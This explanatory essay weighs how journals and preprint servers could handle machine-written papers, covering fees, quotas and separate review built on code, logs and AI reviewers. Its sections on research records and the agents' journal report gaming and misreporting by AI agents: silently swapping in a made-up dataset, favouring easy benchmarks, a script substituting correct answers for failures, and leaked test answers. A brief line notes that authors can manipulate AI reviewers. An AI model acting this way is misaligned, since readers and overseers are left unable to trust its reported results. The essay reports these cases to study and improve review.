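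A journal could waive the fee for students, but that would give paper mills a reason to submit in students' names. It could instead take a deposit and return it unless an editor desk-rejects the paper. *Organization Science* desk-rejected about 70% of the papers with the highest AI scores and about 44% of those with the lowest. At those rates, a $50 deposit would cost the mass producer about $3,500 for 100 papers and the student an average of $22 for one.

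Instead of charging a fee, a journal could also require authors to supply as many reviews as their submissions use. If each paper needs three reviews of three hours each, its authors would owe nine hours of reviewing. The table compares these measures and a cap like arXiv's for authors who work alone.

| Measure | Someone sending 100 papers | A student sending one |
|---|---|---|
| $50 fee | $5,000 | $50 |
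| $50 deposit, lost on desk rejection | About $3,500 | About $22 on average, but $50 in advance |
| Three reviews for each paper | 900 hours | 9 hours |
| Two papers a month | 50 months to send them all | No delay |

A mass producer could use an LLM to meet a duty to review, since an LLM can write 300 reviews almost as easily as 100 papers, though this duty looks like the hardest of these measures to meet honestly. Editors would also get reviews from the people whose judgement they have least reason to trust, and from students who may not be ready to review. With a deposit, teams from countries where English is not the main language would lose their money more often, at least at *Organization Science*. It would be fairer to keep the deposit only when a paper has a fault that its authors could have checked for, such as an invented reference. A careful student would then get her $50 back, though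 she would still have to find the money to submit.

### Quotas compared with fees

Lopez-Lira and Seyfi's *One prompt, one paper* (2026), a working paper that Bichler and Gopal cite, is about the best policy for journals facing a surge in AI submissions. Lawford's *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) models the narrower choice between a quota for each author and a fee for each paper. Lawford sets the two so that reviewers' expected workload is the same, then asks which gives them better papers to read.

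A quota forces authors to choose which papers to submit, and they send what they consider their best work, which gives the journal information it would not otherwise have. But an author with several excellent papers can submit no more than an author with none. A fee allows her to submit them all, but authors differ in what they can pay and what they stand to gain, so the same fee leads them to set different standards for which papers are worth submitting.

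For example, suppose a journal can review only two papers. A student has two manuscripts worth 9 and 8 to readers, and a professor has two worth 6 and 3. With a quota of one submission per author, reviewers get the 9 and the 6, an average of 7.5. If both authors can afford a fee and better papers promise more reward, a suitable fee brings in only the student's two papers, an average of 8.5. But if the student can't afford the fee, while the professor's university covers it and pays a bonus per paper, reviewers get the 6 and the 3, an average of 4.5, which is well below the average under the quota.

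Lawford also finds that a fee set to keep a journal's workload steady can exclude some authors completely when authors have many manuscripts and there is a limit to what any paper is worth. AI makes this more likely because it makes papers easier to produce. As people write more of them, the journal has to keep raising the fee to hold submissions steady, until the fee exceeds what some authors could gain from even their best paper. A fixed quota keeps submissions steady as long as the number of authors stays the same.

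Lawford assumes that authors cannot transfer their quotas. arXiv's cap does not fully meet this condition, because a co-author who has not reached the cap can submit for someone else. The argument for quotas also depends on authors knowing which of their papers is best, and someone who has only skimmed the abstracts of ten machine-written papers cannot judge that. Even so, a quota seems the better first measure for a server with many unfunded authors, and it is simple to try. The American Finance Association's *Call for Papers* for a 2027 session of AI-produced research sets a limit per author and charges no fee.

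### Changing what employers count

Caps and fees do not change how much authors want to publish. HKUST Library argues that the problem will continue as long as institutions judge research by publication and citation counts. The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* told WashU that how to adjust peer review to cope with AI is "the wrong question", and that researchers need to design from scratch a new way of evaluating work.

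One well-known alternative is for hiring committees to consider only a few papers that each applicant chooses. If a committee reads five, a sixth paper helps only if it is better than one of the other five. This works like a quota, except that authors can still post negative results or useful datasets. The earlier comparison of business schools suggests that changing incentives this way would matter.

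Changing the rules for tenure would not remove every reason to submit machine-written papers. SocArXiv found that a disproportionate share of its spam and AI-generated submissions came from independent scholars, who have no university promotion to gain. Some may want recognition for a theory, and others may believe that a chatbot has helped them discover something. Preprint servers would therefore still need some limit of their own.

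Universities also have reasons not to be the first to stop rewarding publication counts. A university that does so may fall in league tables that still use them, and its graduates will be applying for jobs at places that still count publications. Reading papers also takes longer than counting them. A committee that read five papers from each of 200 applicants would have 1,000 to read. It could shortlist 20 applicants and read 100 papers, but if it used publication counts to draw up the shortlist, applicants would still need many papers to get onto it.

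## Separate review for machine-written papers

Caps and fees limit how many papers arrive, but reviewers still have to judge those that do. An ordinary reviewer cannot tell from the text of a machine-written paper which analyses the agent dropped, whether the code does what the methods section describes, or whether any person looked at the analyses or the code. A review designed for such papers would therefore start with the research record, meaning the code, data, logs and prompts that let someone check the results.

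Separate review would also have to be fast. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe using agents to research optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts in five areas. The two researchers estimate that fully reviewing this output would take them months.

### Two conferences for AI scientists

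Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author, so nobody had a reason to hide what AI had done. The organisers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports that they desk-rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. Three LLMs (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each rated the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

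The AI reviewers' scores varied widely, averaging 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. On the papers that a human expert also rated, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. People read only the papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

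The organisers also ran software that searched the web for every reference. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one reference in each of the others. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, which other reference checkers also produce.

Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. But the difference amounts to about four papers and could easily be due to chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

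The International Conference on AI Scientists, also in 2025, reviewed both kinds of paper in the same way. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes the platform the conference used, reports that three AI reviewers assessed each of 82 AI-generated and 32 human-written papers. A human expert then made every final decision and accepted 42 papers. Papers usually got higher AI scores after their authors revised and resubmitted them. The papers may have improved, or the authors may have learned what earned high scores from the AI reviewers.

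### 936 agents and their own journal

Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint site alphaXiv led a far larger experiment, published in November 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) explains that people set the topics and budgets but were told to leave the coding and editing to the agents. Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so anyone could check a result by running code.

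Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for matching claims to evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones, so the lead may be due more to that procedure than to agents in general. There is also reason to be wary of the Gemini ratings, because the judges read only the text. When the researchers gave 21 text-only AI judges a simple test with scrambled words, all of them failed.

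Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts", which suggests a gap larger than 0.39 points. A second comparison did find a larger gap in work on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. The comparison favours people because all the human papers had already passed selection at leading conferences, but a gap of 70 percentage points is hard to explain by selection alone.

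In the last week one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which admitted the weakness. The referees could not tell whether a draft admitted the weakness or hid it. If half of all drafts had such a flaw, a flag would raise the chance that a given draft was flawed from 50% to about 52%.

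Reading the code worked much better. While the referees could not work because the journal's AI credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a mismatch between code and claim in each. One script, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

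A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Criticisms the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Minor ones did so in 24 of 120, so an author who dismissed every minor point would have been wrong one time in five.

### What the research record can show

Luo and colleagues tested how much the research record helps an LLM judge whether AI-generated papers contain faults such as choosing favourable results after the fact. The LLM was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. That is a large improvement, but the LLM was still wrong about one paper in four, which is too often for it to be making decisions.

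Some of the faults they found could not be seen in the papers. In one run, a system called Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset instead of using the one it had been given. According to the log, it did this to speed up the work, but the paper did not mention the switch. In another test, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 had to choose four benchmarks from a list of twenty. When the list included the best earlier score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. A reader of the finished paper would see four reasonable-looking benchmarks and not know that sixteen others were available.

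Four checks on the record seem practical today, and each of them misses something.

A reference check shows that the cited works exist, but someone who knows the subject should still read the few that the argument depends on.

Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported results. This check catches invented results and missing files, but not mistakes in the analysis.

Tracing the numbers means linking every figure in the text to the output file it came from. The server used by the 936 agents kept a ledger of 1.92 million such links, and when other agents recomputed headline findings from the files, they reproduced every one they tested. Each link has to record the experiment, measure and run as well as the value, because a real number can belong to a different result. Papers can also draw false conclusions from correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect,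 68% presented this as proof that there was none. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement, although every point on the graph could have passed a tracing check.

The log shows what the agent tried and left out, but logs are long. Kirgis and colleagues analysed the logs of the shadow evaluations with help from AI and seven people outside their core team. No journal could do that for every paper. An auditor with less time could search the log for analyses that the paper doesn't mention. An author could delete the embarrassing parts of a log before submitting it, so a log kept by the agent's developer or on the journal's own computers would be better evidence.

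Lean gives mathematics a stronger check, but the theorem proved in the code may not be the one stated in the paper, as the 722 OpenAI manuscripts showed. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) points out the same gap in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. Bichler and Gopal handle this well in their paper on journals by listing which of their results Lean has checked, in whole or in part, and which rest on written proofs.

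A formal check establishes whether a theorem is true, but not whether it matters or who deserves credit for the ideas behind it. It also does not guarantee that anyone understands the proof. Torres describes the GRH Polymath project, named after the generalised Riemann hypothesis, in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable proof from a computer-checked one that nobody yet understands. Outside mathematics, as Ma notes, no formal proof is possible, and a well-organised record can only make a paper easier to inspect.

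### Reviews that the venue commissions from AI

Most of these checks need a person at some point, and few people are available to do them. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tested how much AI could help by giving each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

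The system reviewed each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance. It could run calculations and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. When the team planted 783 errors in published papers, the system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of those concerning significance. The test counted only the planted errors that the system caught, so it did not measure how often the system would object to something sound, which was the main failing of the referees in the agents' journal. The system also worked from the PDF alone, without the authors' code.

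Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for spotting technical errors, but found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor points. Of the committee members, 49% said the AI had missed something that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to answer, so enthusiasts and critics may both be overrepresented.

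*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had already judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure. Two other comparisons it cites had conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, while two editors of a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. The choice of model and instructions probably explains some of this difference. Wang and colleagues document that authors can also manipulate AI reviewers into giving better assessments, so an AI review should not by itself decide whether a paper is accepted.

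### Scoring quality and importance separately

AI reviewers are better at finding errors than at judging what matters, and agents are better at careful experiments than at new ideas. A single overall score hides both patterns. Bichler and Gopal argue that a journal's acceptance combines technical validation, which AI can increasingly do in bulk, with a judgement that the work is original and significant. They assume only that people can answer to their field for this judgement, not that they make it more accurately than AI.

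*Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot, on ordinary manuscripts, of a peer review model that scores quality, meaning scientific rigour, separately from impact. Reviewers completed 162 reviews while the same manuscripts went through normal journal review. They kept the two scores apart, and they agreed with one another more about quality than about impact. Reviewers can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that they were right, but it suggests that a rejection for poor quality depends less on which reviewer an author gets than a rejection for lack of importance does.

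### A procedure, applied to the sleep paper

The table sets out one way to combine these checks for a short paper based on public data. The times are rough guesses.

| Stage | Who does it | Cost to the venue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the record complete, and who answers for the paper? | Software | A few cents |
| 2. Is the question worth asking, and is it still open? | Editor | 15 minutes |
| 3. Do the references exist? | Software, then an assistant | 30 minutes |
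| 4. Does the code run, and does every number trace to a file? | Software, then an assistant | 30 minutes |
| 5. What do AI reviewers find in the text, code and log? | Models from two companies | About $5 |
| 6. Is the analysis right, and what did the agent leave out? | Statistician | 3 hours |
| 7. How good is the work, and how important? | Specialist in the field | 2 hours |
| 8. Decision and public report | Editor | 30 minutes |

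Suppose the researcher with the one-prompt sleep paper declares that an agent did everything. At stage 1 she has to upload the code, the agent's log and her prompt, and name herself as guarantor. If she kept only the manuscript, the paper cannot move past stage 1.

At stage 2 the editor searches for earlier papers on sleep and blood pressure that used the same survey. Sleep is one of the most popular factors in such papers, so he will probably find one and end the review after a quarter of an hour. Putting this stage early makes sense if most machine-written papers are sound but unimportant. In Bichler and Gopal's model, the relative benefit of screening for importance and screening for errors depends mainly on the ratio of unimportant papers to flawed ones. A hurried editor may reject a good paper, so the venue should have a second editor check a sample of these rejections.

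Suppose, though, that the paper uses a new round of the survey and the editor lets it through. The software flags eight of its 30 references. The assistant finds that seven are real works with garbled details. The eighth does not exist, and the author has to explain it. At stage 4 the software downloads the data from the survey's website, in case the author's copy differs. It then runs the code, and all the numbers match.

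They would match even if the agent had read "don't know" as 99 hours of sleep. The AI reviewers at stage 5 might notice the error because they can see the code, and so might a simple program that checks for impossible values. Two models are better than one, but they may still miss the same errors. MoltJournal, an experimental server where agents submit and review papers, draws its reviewers from different families of models to reduce that risk.

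The statistician corrects the mistake if nobody else has, then checks the log, which shows that the agent tried 36 pairs of variables and reported one, with a p-value of 0.01. If none of the 36 links were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 84% (1 − 0.95<sup>36</sup>). A standard correction for 36 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0014, so the paper's result is no longer significant. This is the procedure's most valuable finding, and an ordinary reviewer could not have made it.

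The author could now withdraw the paper or rewrite it as an exploratory study that reports all 36 results. If she rewrites it, the specialist at stage 7 might score it high for quality but low for importance, because the survey cannot show cause and effect. A journal would then probably reject it, but a preprint server could post it with both scores and a list of the checks it had passed.

The full procedure takes six and three-quarter hours of human work, less than the nine hours needed for three ordinary reviews. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $680, including the AI reviews. That is about 45 times the $15 that Sakana once gave as the cost of a machine-written paper. Ordinary reviewers are unpaid, but few statisticians would volunteer to read agents' logs, so a venue would probably have to pay them. However, many papers would stop at the first two stages, which would cost the venue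 almost nothing.

### Objections to a separate track

Authors can avoid a separate track by not declaring what AI did. A researcher who admits to using one prompt gets a three-hour audit and could avoid it by saying nothing, because an ordinary reviewer never sees the log. Agents4Science did not have this problem, because machine-written papers had few other venues. A general journal could reduce the advantage of not declaring by asking every author for code and data and auditing a few undeclared papers at random. Venues could also make the track attractive. For example, a preprint server with a monthly cap might exempt papers whose records had passed the checks, which would suit people who produce many sound results.

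A separate track may also stigmatise good work. Some of the AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested marked papers down for disclosing an agent's work, and hiring committees might react to a label in the same way. The label could instead describe the checks made on the paper. For example, it could state that a named statistician had audited the code and that the paper reports every test the agent ran. This would give readers more information than most human-written papers can.

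The strongest objection to separate review is that the same checks would improve every paper, since people were picking out their best results long before agents existed. A two-track system also needs a boundary, and the supervised sleep paper would fit both tracks because an agent ran the analysis and a person wrote the text. It would be more sensible to choose the checks according to what AI did. For example, if an agent wrote the code, someone would audit it regardless of who wrote the paper.

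Machine-written papers are still a good place to start, because an agent can log everything it tries without extra effort. A researcher who spends months exploring survey data by hand may not remember how many links she tested. Laboratory research will be harder to include, whoever does it, because the record covers only what reached a computer. Rerunning the code will not show whether anyone measured blood pressure correctly or whether they measured it at all.
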